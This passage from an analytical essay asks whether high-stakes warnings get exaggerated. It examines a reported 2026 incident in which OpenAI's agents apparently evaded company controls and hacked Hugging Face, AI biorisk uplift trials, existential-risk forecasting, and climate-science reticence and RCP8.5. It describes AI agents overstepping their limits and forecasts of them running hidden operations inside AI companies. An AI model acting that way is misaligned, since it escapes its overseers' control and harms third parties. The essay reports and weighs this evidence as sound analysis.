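In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, lists five things she had got wrong beforehand, including the scale of the agents' activity, which was much larger than she had assumed. She then wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack seemed "more than 50%" of the way to a complete takeover by AI. This was not a probability, but someone skimming could mistake it for one, and at least one reader thought she meant that a takeover might come within six months. Cotra expanded the passage to give a narrower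 forecast, that within six months (by about the end of February 2027) agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. That would be serious, but several steps short of a takeover.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced "a significant security incident", but the press report by Fatimah (2026) shifted the emphasis to the model going rogue, with the headline *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*.

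### From warning to cyberattacks

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026). It forecast that many other models, including open ones, would soon have comparable abilities, but gave no date or probability.

OpenAI's disclosure seems unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, though Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, noted that some commentators suspected one. A company that sells powerful models may benefit when people believe they are dangerously powerful, but OpenAI was admitting that its own controls had failed and that its models had broken into another company. AISI, which has no model to sell, had found troubling behaviour in models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

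Evidence on the forecast arrived within months. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, or with illicitly resold access to other models. Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (December 2026) reported that the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October.

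OpenAI was therefore right that dangerous use would spread beyond the leading companies, and this happened soon after its warning. But the British agency added that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent rather than novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. People directed these attacks, whereas OpenAI had warned above all about agents taking dangerous actions that no human directed. Neither agency's report confirms that part of the warning. Some of the rise may also reflect closer attention, since investigators who have just read about AI agents are more likely to look for them.

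### Biological weapons

The idea that AI could help terrorists start a pandemic reached governments before there was much evidence for it. In a 2023 study, three groups of three or four students without scientific training used chatbots to explore how someone might plan a biological attack. The researchers said their findings suggested that such models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible". They had no comparison group using only the internet, so they could not tell what the chatbots had added.

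Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed this and later work in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. A RAND study with 45 participants and an OpenAI study with 100 did include the comparison, and neither found that AI gave a statistically significant advantage. Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" for one of its models without saying whether it was significant. None of the studies tested whether better information would help anyone complete the physical work. Meanwhile, biological risk had featured at two international summits and in American and European rules. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the existing evidence did not support the popular concern, but they did not rule out danger from future models. Several of them worked for Cohere and Mistral, AI companies that would have to comply with such rules. That is a reason to check their reasoning as carefully as a worried advocate's, but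 the gaps they found in the studies were real.

Results since then have diverged. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment on biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On three of the four tests with an expert benchmark, they also beat the experts, who had worked without AI. The models alone often did better than novices using them.

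In laboratory work, however, a trial found no clear overall benefit from AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes how 153 novices were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI while spending up to eight weeks on a series of laboratory tasks. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without. Active Site, which ran the trial, adds in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 smaller parts of the work, though the overall trend was not statistically significant.

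Those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would probably not have detected it. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence about smaller effects or newer models. One reviewer's 2026 literature search found only 11 relevant trials with a comparison group.

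AI companies have become more worried. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that in December 2025 OpenAI described a new model as "on the cusp" of being able to help novices cause severe biological harm. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to a model released in early 2026, while saying it was unsure how test results translated into real attacks. Dario Amodei was less tentative in an essay, where he feared that if enough malicious people had an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". That conclusion may follow, but it depends on whether AI makes such attacks easy, which the trials are trying to test. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more worried about AI helping skilled people than novices.

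The 2023 claim therefore went well beyond its evidence, and nobody has yet shown it to be true. But anyone who still cites the 2024 null results as proof that AI adds nothing is judging current systems by old ones, a mistake Samuel Bowman described.

### One chance in thirty

Advocates sometimes support a warning with a single number. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic by 2100 at one in 30, and from a natural pandemic at one in 10,000. He said these figures could easily be three times too high or too low.

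David Thorstad's series *Exaggerating the risks* examines estimates like these, including some for AI. In Part 13 (2023), he looks through Ord's chapter on pandemics for an argument that supports Ord's estimate of one in 30, and doesn't find one. Ord describes the Soviet biological weapons programme's 9,000 scientists and vast stockpiles, but not how far it fell short of a useful weapon. He shows that dangerous germs have escaped from laboratories, but not that an escape could end civilisation. Thorstad objects that "questions are not arguments" when Ord, at the crucial point, asks what will happen when more people are able to create a pandemic.

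Readers raised some good objections. Thorstad had said that 10,000 repetitions of COVID-19 would not cause an existential catastrophe. One reader answered that the right comparison was 10,000 different pandemics, some of them far deadlier. The reader also pointed out that evidence from 2023 cannot show what amateurs will be able to do in 2085.

A reader who generally admired Thorstad's work complained that he, too, had exaggerated. Thorstad wrote that most experts were deeply sceptical of Ord's claim, but the reader found that his support was a few research groups and one expert panel, with no count of how many experts held which view. Thorstad also cited a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters cut their median estimate of existential risk from biology from 0.1 to 0.01 percent, but he did not mention that the subject experts in the same tournament raised theirs from 0.7 to 1 percent.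 Ord's figure is about three times the experts' and more than 300 times the superforecasters', so whether it looks extreme depends on which group it is compared with.

The complaint weakens Thorstad's claim about consensus, but it doesn't supply the argument missing from Ord's chapter. It also shows that a person can overstate how many experts agree with him without believing that humanity's survival is at stake.

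### Whether the numbers mean anything

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose basing policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. They argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a probability should carry no weight unless a method supports it. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, and an astronomer can combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the chance of a large one. But nothing like extinction by AI has ever happened, and no accepted theory describes how it would, so forecasters have only their own judgement to rely on.

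Those judgements differ widely. Participants in the same tournament, held in 2022, spent months trying to persuade one another, but the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 still ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent, with a median of 3 percent. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 percent.

A forecaster's record cannot show who is right either, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes exaggerating a very small risk. The Brier score, for example, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome. If a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to a one-in-a-million event and it doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.0001. An honest forecast of 50 percent for a coin toss gets a penalty of 0.25, which is 2,500 times as large. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with one who is identical except for never going below 1 percent. They calculate that it would take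 about a trillion forecasts to tell the two apart reliably. Another common scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a zero chance to something that then happens, so an uncertain forecaster has reason to choose the higher end of a range.

They suspect the estimates are too high for social reasons as well. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to study it, and within the AI safety community, giving a high estimate can signal commitment. They leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof.

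One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. Forecasters have also badly underestimated AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and AI experts 8.6 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. This weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' lower estimates of extinction risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor would if they had to choose. It doesn't show that either group's estimates were too low, because a person can misjudge the speed of progress and still be right about its danger.

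Their argument is strong against treating 3 percent as a measurement, but weaker against telling a senator, "My guess is 3 percent, and informed people range from almost zero to more than 10." The senator has to decide on a bill anyway, and without that estimate will rely on an unstated guess.

Some of the numbers may not even be guesses. In a forum discussion of why people in the community give such high estimates, one participant suggested that 5 percent often means "can't rule it out". Hardly anyone in the community seemed to say 0.1 percent, though with so much uncertainty one would expect answers ranging from one in 20 to one in a million. The suggestion would help explain why even people who had barely considered the question gave a median of 5 percent in the AI Impacts survey.

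Another participant said they had reached a similar number, near 5 percent, by finding the experts' arguments persuasive and then lowering their estimate because they worried about social pressure among those experts. The same participant warned that if listeners habitually halve what experts tell them, an expert who wants them to believe 20 percent has a reason to say 40. Others doubted that anyone did this.

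A survey could test whether people who put the chance of extinction at 5 percent mean the number literally. It could ask half the respondents for a percentage and the other half to choose from a list of odds ranging from one in two to one in ten million. If the second group's median fell far below 5 percent, many in the first group had probably meant only that extinction was possible. An advocate who quotes their 5 percent as a considered estimate would then be exaggerating without knowing it.

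### Which way the errors lean

A warning that does not come true may still have been correct. If ten independent dangers each have a 10 percent chance of occurring, there is about a 35 percent chance that none of them will, even if every estimate is right. A forecaster is dishonest only if they claimed more than they believed or than the evidence could support at the time. By that test, OpenAI's caution about GPT-2 was a poor but honest forecast, and the 2023 claim about pandemics would be an overstatement even if an attack happened tomorrow.

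| Warning | The original, set against its evidence | What others did with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Too worried, with doubts stated | Dropped the doubts |
| AI and pandemics, 2023 | Too strong | Built policy on it early |
| Scheming papers, 2024–25 | Wording often too strong | Exaggerated the findings, then the criticism |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Title more definite than the forecast | Took the title as the forecast |
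| OpenAI on cyber risk, 2026 | Right about the spread, unproven on agents acting alone | Some suspected a stunt |

The wording in this small sample tends towards alarm, and people usually make it more alarming when they retell it. But predictions of AI capabilities have often been too low. The tournament's forecasters badly underestimated mathematical progress, Cotra underestimated the Hugging Face incident, and AISI admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider the risk of giving its agents internet access. If worry for humanity had biased all these people's judgement in the same direction, AI's progress should have surprised them less often.

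There is no proof in any of these cases that anyone knowingly stated a falsehood. Lynch's wish to educate people by shocking them comes closest to the suspected motive, but his team disclosed how it had produced the result. The other overstatements have too many possible causes to be attributed to the stakes. A company gains from seeming powerful, a scientist from a striking title and a newspaper from a frightening headline, whether or not they think the stakes are extreme.

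## When climate scientists understated the danger

Climate scientists have published projections since the 1980s, so researchers can now compare many of them with what happened. Sceptics have often accused climate scientists of alarmism. Some climate scientists believe their colleagues made the opposite mistake. They call it scientific reticence, a reluctance to state alarming conclusions that the evidence supports. If they are right, believing the stakes are high doesn't always lead people to exaggerate.

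### Hansen's complaint

James Hansen, then a climate scientist at NASA, once testified in a lawsuit that car manufacturers had brought against California's air regulator. He said that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if greenhouse gas emissions kept growing. Hansen (2007) recalls in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* that the manufacturers' lawyer told him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed with him, and he couldn't think of one on the spot. Yet he had sensed from conversations and emails that the relevant scientists were deeply worried.

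They were worried about the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica. Wet, melting snow is darker, so it absorbs more sunlight. Much of the meltwater runs down through the ice and lubricates its base, so the ice slides towards the sea faster. Warm seawater also thins the floating ice shelves that hold back the ice behind them. In West Antarctica, the ice behind the shelves rests on rock well below sea level.

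Because these processes reinforce one another, Hansen expected the loss of ice to accelerate. As an illustration, he supposed that the ice sheets would add 1 cm to sea level between 2005 and 2015 and that this amount would double every decade. By 2095 they would have added about 5 metres, half of it in the last ten years. At a steady 1 cm per decade, they would have added only 9 cm. But by 2025 the two totals would differ by just 1 cm, so clear proof of acceleration would take a long time to appear. Hansen admitted that he couldn't prove his doubling time was right.

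Hansen suggested several causes of reticence. Journals more readily accept papers that are cautious and full of caveats. After the glaciologist John Mercer warned in 1978 that West Antarctica's ice might disintegrate, Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative. Funders also seemed to prefer cautious scientists. After Hansen published a paper on the effects of fossil fuels in 1981, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his research and criticised the paper. He also thought scientists worry more about "crying wolf" than about "fiddling while Rome burns" because the embarrassment of a false alarm comes sooner.

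Hansen conceded that he could not prove any of this. Like Leahy and Alfour, who accused AI researchers of hiding their fears, he relied partly on private conversations. His best evidence was a report from a 1989 conference, held after he had told Congress that human-made warming had begun. Participants told a journalist that most of them would probably agree with him in a secret ballot, and that it bothered them to hear a scientist tell Congress things they were reluctant to say themselves. But Hansen acknowledged that some glaciologists kept quiet about rapid sea level rise because they didn't expect it.

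He wanted the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, to remain cautious because he thought caution gave its conclusions authority. So he proposed that the US National Academy of Sciences hear the evidence on ice sheets and promptly publish a report in plain language, with appropriate caveats.

Nine years later, Hansen (2016) wrote in *Dangerous Scientific Reticence* that the problem had grown worse. The title of a paper he submitted with colleagues called 2°C of warming "highly dangerous". After reviewers and the journal's editorial board objected, they had to settle for "could be dangerous", which Hansen thought anyone could conclude with little or no research. He compared the risk to a dark street full of robbers, which is dangerous even if a walker might get home safely. He was right that a danger need not be certain, but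 calling something dangerous also involves a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, so an editor could object to the word without wanting to hide the evidence.

### The ice missing from the 2007 range

The best-known example in the reticence debate is the sea-level projection in the IPCC's 2007 report. The report projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 cm between the end of the twentieth century and the 2090s, depending on emissions and on which models proved right. This range included the expansion of warming seawater, melting mountain glaciers, and snowfall and melting on the surface of the ice sheets, but excluded any further acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea.

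Satellite and field measurements had recently shown glaciers speeding up in Greenland and West Antarctica, but existing models could not reproduce this. The IPCC (2007) therefore assumed that the ice would keep flowing at its 1993–2003 rate, which added about 3 cm to projected sea-level rise. In the full report, it also tested two other assumptions. If the recent speed-up faded, the total would fall by 2 cm. If it grew in step with global temperature, the top of the range would rise by 10 to 20 cm. The IPCC said it couldn't tell which of the three was most likely. In its summary for policymakers, it added that "larger values cannot be excluded".

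Richard Alley, a glaciologist and a lead author, explained this choice by saying that many people had urged the authors to extrapolate, but they refused because they didn't know enough. Another author, Jonathan Gregory, told Scienceline (2007) that some scientists suspected the faster flow was temporary and might not be due to global warming. He expected the ice sheets to take centuries to melt.

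Many news reports treated the new range as good news, because the range in the previous report, from 2001, had gone up to 88 cm. The oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf (2007) explained in *The IPCC sea level numbers* that the two figures measured different things. Most of the apparent improvement disappears when they are compared on the same basis.

| Adjustment to the 2001 figure | Top of the range |
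|---|---|
| None | 88 cm |
| Leave out the extra allowance for uncertainty about land ice | 70 cm |
| Stop at 2095 instead of 2100 | 65 cm |
| Use a 90 percent range instead of a 95 percent range | 62 cm |
| The 2007 report's own figure | 59 cm |

Scientists had become less sure about the ice, so the authors moved this uncertainty from the range to the text. Readers who saw only the range got the impression that scientists had become more sure.

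The worst case was higher than 59 cm. Rahmstorf estimated that faster ice flow could add 20 cm or more, and that the highest warming in the same report, which the sea level range didn't cover, could add roughly another 15 cm. That makes 94 cm, and he thought a rise of more than a metre was possible. He thought people planning for risk needed to consider a much wider range, but stressed that he wasn't predicting a rise that large or calling the IPCC's estimates wrong.

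Rahmstorf was in the German delegation at the Paris meeting that settled the summary's wording. The delegation proposed removing the doubtful 3 cm from the table to make clear that the table excluded changes in ice flow altogether. Nobody supported this, partly because the authors couldn't recalculate the numbers quickly. The Germans also failed to get the summary to mention that the models had underestimated past sea level rise. Only the main report mentioned this.

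The IPCC disclosed the danger. It stated in the table's heading that the figures excluded rapid changes in ice flow, and it warned in another volume of its 2007 report that melting ice sheets could raise the sea by 4 to 6 metres or more over centuries to millennia. But many people repeated the number without the explanation, as happened with the title of *AI 2027*. The IPCC authors had considered calling the figures a probable lower bound, which would have required no new science and been much harder to mistake for reassurance.

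### Erring on the side of least drama

Hansen offered his own experience as evidence. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) looked for a pattern by reviewing studies that compared earlier projections with observations.

The clearest underestimate was for sea level. The IPCC's 2001 report projected a rise of less than 2 mm a year, but the sea rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic sea ice also shrank faster than expected. In the summer of 2007 its area fell well below the IPCC's worst case. It recovered somewhat in the following years, then reached another record low in 2012. Global temperature rose by 0.33°C in the 16 years after 1990, towards the top of the projected range. The main overestimates were in the IPCC's first report, in 1990, which projected more warming and a somewhat faster rise in sea level than occurred.

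Brysse and colleagues concluded that climate scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama". They attributed this to professional norms of restraint, objectivity, scepticism, rationality, dispassion and moderation rather than to a simple fear of being wrong, since a projection can be wrong in either direction. A scientist who values these norms may distrust a conclusion because it is frightening, and demand more evidence for it than for a less dramatic one. Statistical convention has a similar effect, because researchers usually take more care to avoid false positives than false negatives.

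To show that politics is not the only cause, they described the dispute over whether a meteorite killed the dinosaurs. No industry had anything to lose, but many geologists resisted the idea, partly because it seemed too dramatic. One palaeontologist said that his colleagues preferred explanations that caused "minimum astonishment".

They also found evidence that scientists feared being accused of alarmism. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. Late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and conservative newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf. A spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

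Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told the researchers that climate scientists' best guesses had often been more severe than the figures in IPCC reports. He thought assessments followed a rule that if you cry wolf too often, nobody believes you when the danger is real. The earlier argument about exposure also applies to this kind of caution. A scientist who understated today's danger to protect the credibility of a later warning would be distorting the evidence because the stakes were high. Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC reports, thought attacks on the climate scientist Ben Santer after the 1995 report had made later authors more careful.

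These interviews are valuable because few scientists admit to such things, but both men were describing other people's motives. The comparisons are also limited, because several of the studies used much of the same data. Brysse and colleagues acknowledged that the studies covered only a small share of all climate projections. Michael Oppenheimer, one of Brysse's three co-authors, had publicly criticised the IPCC's treatment of ice sheets in 2007. The sea level record was also short, and the IPCC had warned that natural variation might account for about 1 mm of the yearly rise between 1993 and 2003. Without that millimetre, the observed rise would have been about 2.3 mm a year, which is still above the projection.

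### The case against a general bias

The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt called this evidence "weak tea" in *The best case for worst case scenarios* (2019), a post on the climate science blog RealClimate. He argued that the examples show a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning. On this view, the IPCC's authors left out faster ice flow because they couldn't calculate it, and they would also have left out a reassuring process they couldn't calculate.

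Schmidt pointed out that many scientists readily make dramatic predictions, some of which have failed. He and others criticised forecasts that Arctic sea ice was about to vanish, saying the forecasters had merely extended a curve without a physical basis. He and his colleagues had made their own dramatic prediction about Arctic ozone in 2005, and he judged that it had been skilful. He also complained that the charge of reticence is hard to disprove, because people expect reticent scientists to deny it.

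Some people think climate scientists play down the worst cases because they believe fear makes the public give up, while hope encourages it to act. This motive is closer to the suspicion that high stakes corrupt honest communication, but Schmidt found little evidence for it. Scientists with this motive would have to believe that understating the danger would motivate people more than the truth, despite the damage to their credibility if anyone found out. They would also have to express hope they didn't feel.

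He explains the IPCC's decision, but the decision could still push the estimate in one direction. The authors' own alternatives ranged from 2 cm less to 20 cm more. If a missing process is much more likely to add to the danger than to reduce it, leaving it out produces an underestimate, even if nobody intends it.

### What later comparisons found

The IPCC's sea-level projections look more accurate when compared with longer records. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* (2025) describes a check of the IPCC's 1996 report against 30 years of satellite measurements. The report projected a rise of almost 8 cm, and the sea rose by about 9 cm. But the report underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by more than 2 cm, so its other estimates must have been about 1 cm too high in total, which partly offset the error. Comparing only the totals would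 have hidden the ice-sheet error, the weakness that worried Hansen.

The IPCC's 2013 report included rapid changes in the ice sheets, and its sea-level projections have done well so far. *The evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6* (Slangen, Palmer and colleagues, 2023) found them highly consistent with observations from 2007 to 2018. *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* (Camargo, Malagón-Santos and colleagues, 2026) extended the check to 2022 and found that projections and measurements agreed, within their margins of error, across most of the ocean area studied. The global average rise was 3.7 mm a year, slightly below the projected 4.0 mm. The projections tended to overestimate the part due to melting ice and other water moving from land to sea, the reverse of the earlier error.

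None of this tests the worst case for 2100. By Hansen's calculations, even a catastrophic acceleration would barely have shown up yet, so a projection can match observations for the first 15 years and still miss most of the danger.

For now, the only way to assess the high end is to compare forecasts with one another. *Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections* (Garner, Weiss and colleagues, 2018) compares 74 studies published since 1983. Central estimates stayed fairly steady, but the range of upper estimates fell from 1.3–1.8 metres in the 1980s to 0.6–0.9 metres by 2007, then widened to 0.5–2.5 metres after 2013. For high emissions, most upper estimates from individual studies were above the IPCC's.

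Part of that gap comes from how the ranges were defined. The IPCC's 2013 report gave a "likely" range of 52 to 98 cm for high emissions, meaning at least a 66 percent chance that the true figure fell inside it. The chance of a rise above 98 cm could therefore be as high as one in six. Many other studies set the top of their range so that the chance of exceeding it was only one in twenty, which would make their upper estimates higher even if everyone agreed about the ice.

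Some researchers remain dissatisfied with existing projections. Perrette and Mengel (2025), in *Relative sea level projections constrained by historical trends at tide gauge sites*, write that these often do not align with past data, and they use historical records to produce local projections that do. ICCI's *IPCC Projections of 2100 Sea-level Rise May Be Too Conservative* describes a study that related past temperatures to the speed of sea level rise and concluded that the maximum of 1.1 metres in recent IPCC reports was too low. Spratt (2025) was still asking *Is scientific reticence hindering climate understanding?*

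In its latest assessment, the IPCC began drawing a separate dashed curve for ice-sheet processes that are unlikely and poorly understood but would have severe effects. Readers can now see a high figure without mistaking it for the expected one.

### Fear, consensus or missing models

Fear of being called alarmist, consensus procedures and missing models could each have produced the 2007 range. They predict different errors elsewhere.

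| Explanation | Errors it predicts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of being called alarmist | Low projections for anything frightening, and experts who privately expect worse | Warming was close to projections, but some experts reportedly expected worse |
| Consensus procedures | Group reports that are less extreme than individual studies | True of high-end sea level estimates, though partly because of definitions |
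| Missing models | Errors in whatever the models leave out, which shrink once models include it | Fits the ice sheets, but models included Arctic sea ice and still underestimated its loss |

Missing models were the main reason scientists understated the danger. The 1996 report projected total sea level rise nearly correctly but underestimated the ice sheets' contribution, and the shortfall disappeared after the IPCC included rapid ice loss. The 2013 projections slightly overestimated the contribution from land, which also counts against a constant bias towards reassurance. Models can also understate the danger by responding too slowly, as those of Arctic sea ice did.

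But gaps in the models cannot fully explain the understatement, because scientists can make allowances for what their models omit. Garner and colleagues cite a 2014 survey that asked experts for their own judgement. These experts knew about the same gaps, yet most expected the sea to rise by more than the IPCC's "likely" range. An IPCC author who shared that judgement would have needed published studies and the agreement of colleagues before putting it in the report. The need for published studies was a severe restriction in 2007, because nobody had published a new global projection since 2001.

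Fear is the explanation with the weakest support, although it comes closest to dishonesty. Shanklin and Harris described it, and it may well have affected what some scientists told reporters or were willing to sign. But if fear had shaped the projections, it should have lowered the temperature figures too, since the sceptics were disputing global warming itself.

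## When climate warnings went too far

People who accuse climate scientists of alarmism often quote what the climatologist Stephen Schneider told *Discover* magazine in October 1989. He said that scientists had promised to tell the whole truth, including every doubt and caveat, but that as human beings they also wanted to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, which required public support and a lot of media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he said, and "make little mention of any doubts we might have". He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. He said each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, and that he hoped this meant "being both".

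Critics usually left out the last sentence of Schneider's remark. ClimateSight's *The Schneider Quote* (2009) mentions a Detroit editorial that attacked him over it, although he had been criticising soundbites, not recommending them. In March 1996 the economist Julian Simon, writing in the American Physical Society's newsletter, quoted him as saying "Scientists should consider stretching the truth", which he had never said. Simon told the editor about the mistake after the issue had gone to press. Schneider (1996) complained in reply that even Simon's corrected version left out the context, which was that nobody gets enough time in the media to give either all the caveats or all the plausible dangers. According to Times Higher Education's *No grey areas in a green's world*, he said he had meant the lines about scary scenarios as a tongue-in-cheek caricature.

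Schneider's two remedies were for scientists to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, such as a car speeding towards a bend in fog, and to back up each short statement with articles and books that gave the caveats. He also thought they should say which of their probabilities were subjective, and should tell audiences that what to do about a danger is a choice about values.

His critics misrepresented him, but the full quotation is not entirely reassuring. If scientists have to balance honesty against effectiveness, they may sometimes give up a little honesty. Hoping for both doesn't help them decide what to say when a ten-second clip is too short to include their doubts. Gavin Schmidt thinks it is mostly pointless for scientists to tailor a message to its expected effect, because nobody knows with any certainty what that effect will be.

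### How the worst case became "business as usual"

Climate models can't predict how much coal people will burn, so researchers supply them with scenarios of future emissions. In 2011 they published four, named after the extra heat that greenhouse gases and other influences would trap by 2100. The highest was RCP8.5, for 8.5 watts per square metre. *RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) describes the future this scenario assumes. The population reaches 12 billion by 2100, incomes grow slowly, energy efficiency improves at about half its historical rate, governments adopt no climate policy, and coal use rises almost tenfold.

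The team that developed RCP8.5 called it a "relatively conservative business as usual case", meaning that it was at the high end of the futures without climate policy. Around 90 percent of the published no-policy scenarios projected less trapped heat, according to *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019). But RCP8.5 was the only one of the four RCP scenarios that assumed no climate policy, so researchers tended to use it to show what would happen if governments did nothing. Its developers had warned against using it this way, because the four scenarios rested on different assumptions about population and technology. A fuller set covering the whole range of no-policy futures came out in 2017, about five years late. By then hundreds of papers had called RCP8.5 "business as usual". Keywan Riahi, one of its developers, told Hausfather that he wished he had been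 clearer.

The label made a large difference. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) put warming by 2100 at nearly 5°C under RCP8.5 and about 3.5°C under the average no-policy scenario. A city might sensibly build its sea wall for a one-in-ten worst case, but it should know that it is planning for that case and not the average one.

In the late 1990s, scientists at the IPCC debated whether to say how likely each of its emissions scenarios was. Schneider argued that they should, because otherwise people who used the scenarios would have to work out the probabilities for themselves. Others answered that nobody can estimate such probabilities a century ahead, and the IPCC assigned none. As Schneider had expected, users then made their own judgments, and many treated the most extreme scenario as the most likely.

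### The criticism and the defence

In January 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters published an article in *Nature* asking colleagues to stop presenting the worst-case emissions scenario, RCP8.5, as the most likely outcome. It was growing less plausible every year because coal use had levelled off and clean energy had become much cheaper. They added that the case for limiting warming did not depend on the threat of 5°C.

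In *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2021), Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie called the continuing misuse of climate scenarios one of the century's most significant failures of scientific integrity so far. They counted almost 7,200 papers published between the start of 2020 and mid-June 2021 that used RCP8.5, a high-emissions scenario. In its successor, SSP5-8.5, coal even becomes the main fuel for the world's cars.

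But Pielke and Ritchie explained the original choice without blaming alarmism. They wrote that the IPCC wanted continuity with its earlier scenarios, and that modellers wanted emissions high enough for the effects of warming to stand out from natural variation. They did find one sign of pressure from people worried about the stakes. After the IPCC published scenarios without probabilities in 2000, some environmental groups complained that these implied that emissions might fall a little without climate policy. The complaint gave a political reason to prefer a frightening baseline, but it came from campaigners, and only after the scenarios were published.

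In *Climate Scenarios and Reality*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, several scientists defended the use of RCP8.5. One, who worked at Columbia University and NASA, was using it to study what happens as the Earth passes certain temperatures, so it hardly matters whether the warming stops at 3°C or continues. She agreed that scientists should stop calling the scenario business as usual. Others at NASA objected that counting the papers that mention a scenario doesn't show whether their results depend on its being realistic. These are good defenses of using RCP8.5 in physical experiments, but they don't justify using it to tell a government what damage to expect.

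*RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) also defended the scenario on the grounds that it matched total emissions to date within 1 percent. This is weak evidence about 2100, because the four pathways had barely begun to diverge. But experts disagreed about how likely RCP8.5 was, so someone who took it seriously in 2018 was not necessarily being dishonest. Hausfather cites a survey that gave it a 5 percent chance among no-policy futures, and a study co-authored by the economist William Nordhaus that put the chance of exceeding it at 35 percent. A later analysis, *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*, found that emissions in 2100 had well under a 1 percent chance of exceeding those in SSP5-8.5.

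### The scenarios of 2026

In April 2026 the group that designs scenarios for the next round of climate models dropped the old high-emissions pathway. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O’Neill and colleagues (2026) wrote that such emissions "have become implausible" because of cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent trends. The final versions came out on 1 September. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model.

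| Scenario | CO2 emitted, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Central estimate of warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5, the old highest | about 7,600 | 4.7°C |
| SSP3-7.0, the old second highest | 5,140 | 3.7°C |
| New "high", in which governments roll back climate policy | 3,820 | 3.3°C |
| New "medium", in which 2025 policies continue | 2,814 | 2.9°C |

On 17 May, President Trump announced that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" Eos' *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario* replies that the scenario, RCP8.5, was never a forecast. Its developers did not intend it as one, but many scientists had presented it that way.

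Some defenders say the world moved away from RCP8.5 because people heeded the warnings. Chris Field and Marcia McNutt, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, made this argument in 2021, and it is partly right. Current policies lead to about 1.7°C less warming than SSP5-8.5. Hausfather attributes roughly 0.7°C of the difference to real progress and the other 1°C to a baseline that was never likely. The danger also remains. Hausfather and colleagues point out that warming continues after 2100 in both new scenarios in the table, and that scientists now expect worse damage from each degree than they used to.

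The new scenarios again have no probabilities, and Van Vuuren and colleagues call plausibility a subjective judgement. They warn that nobody should treat the "medium" scenario as the most likely future, but many people probably will because it continues present policies.

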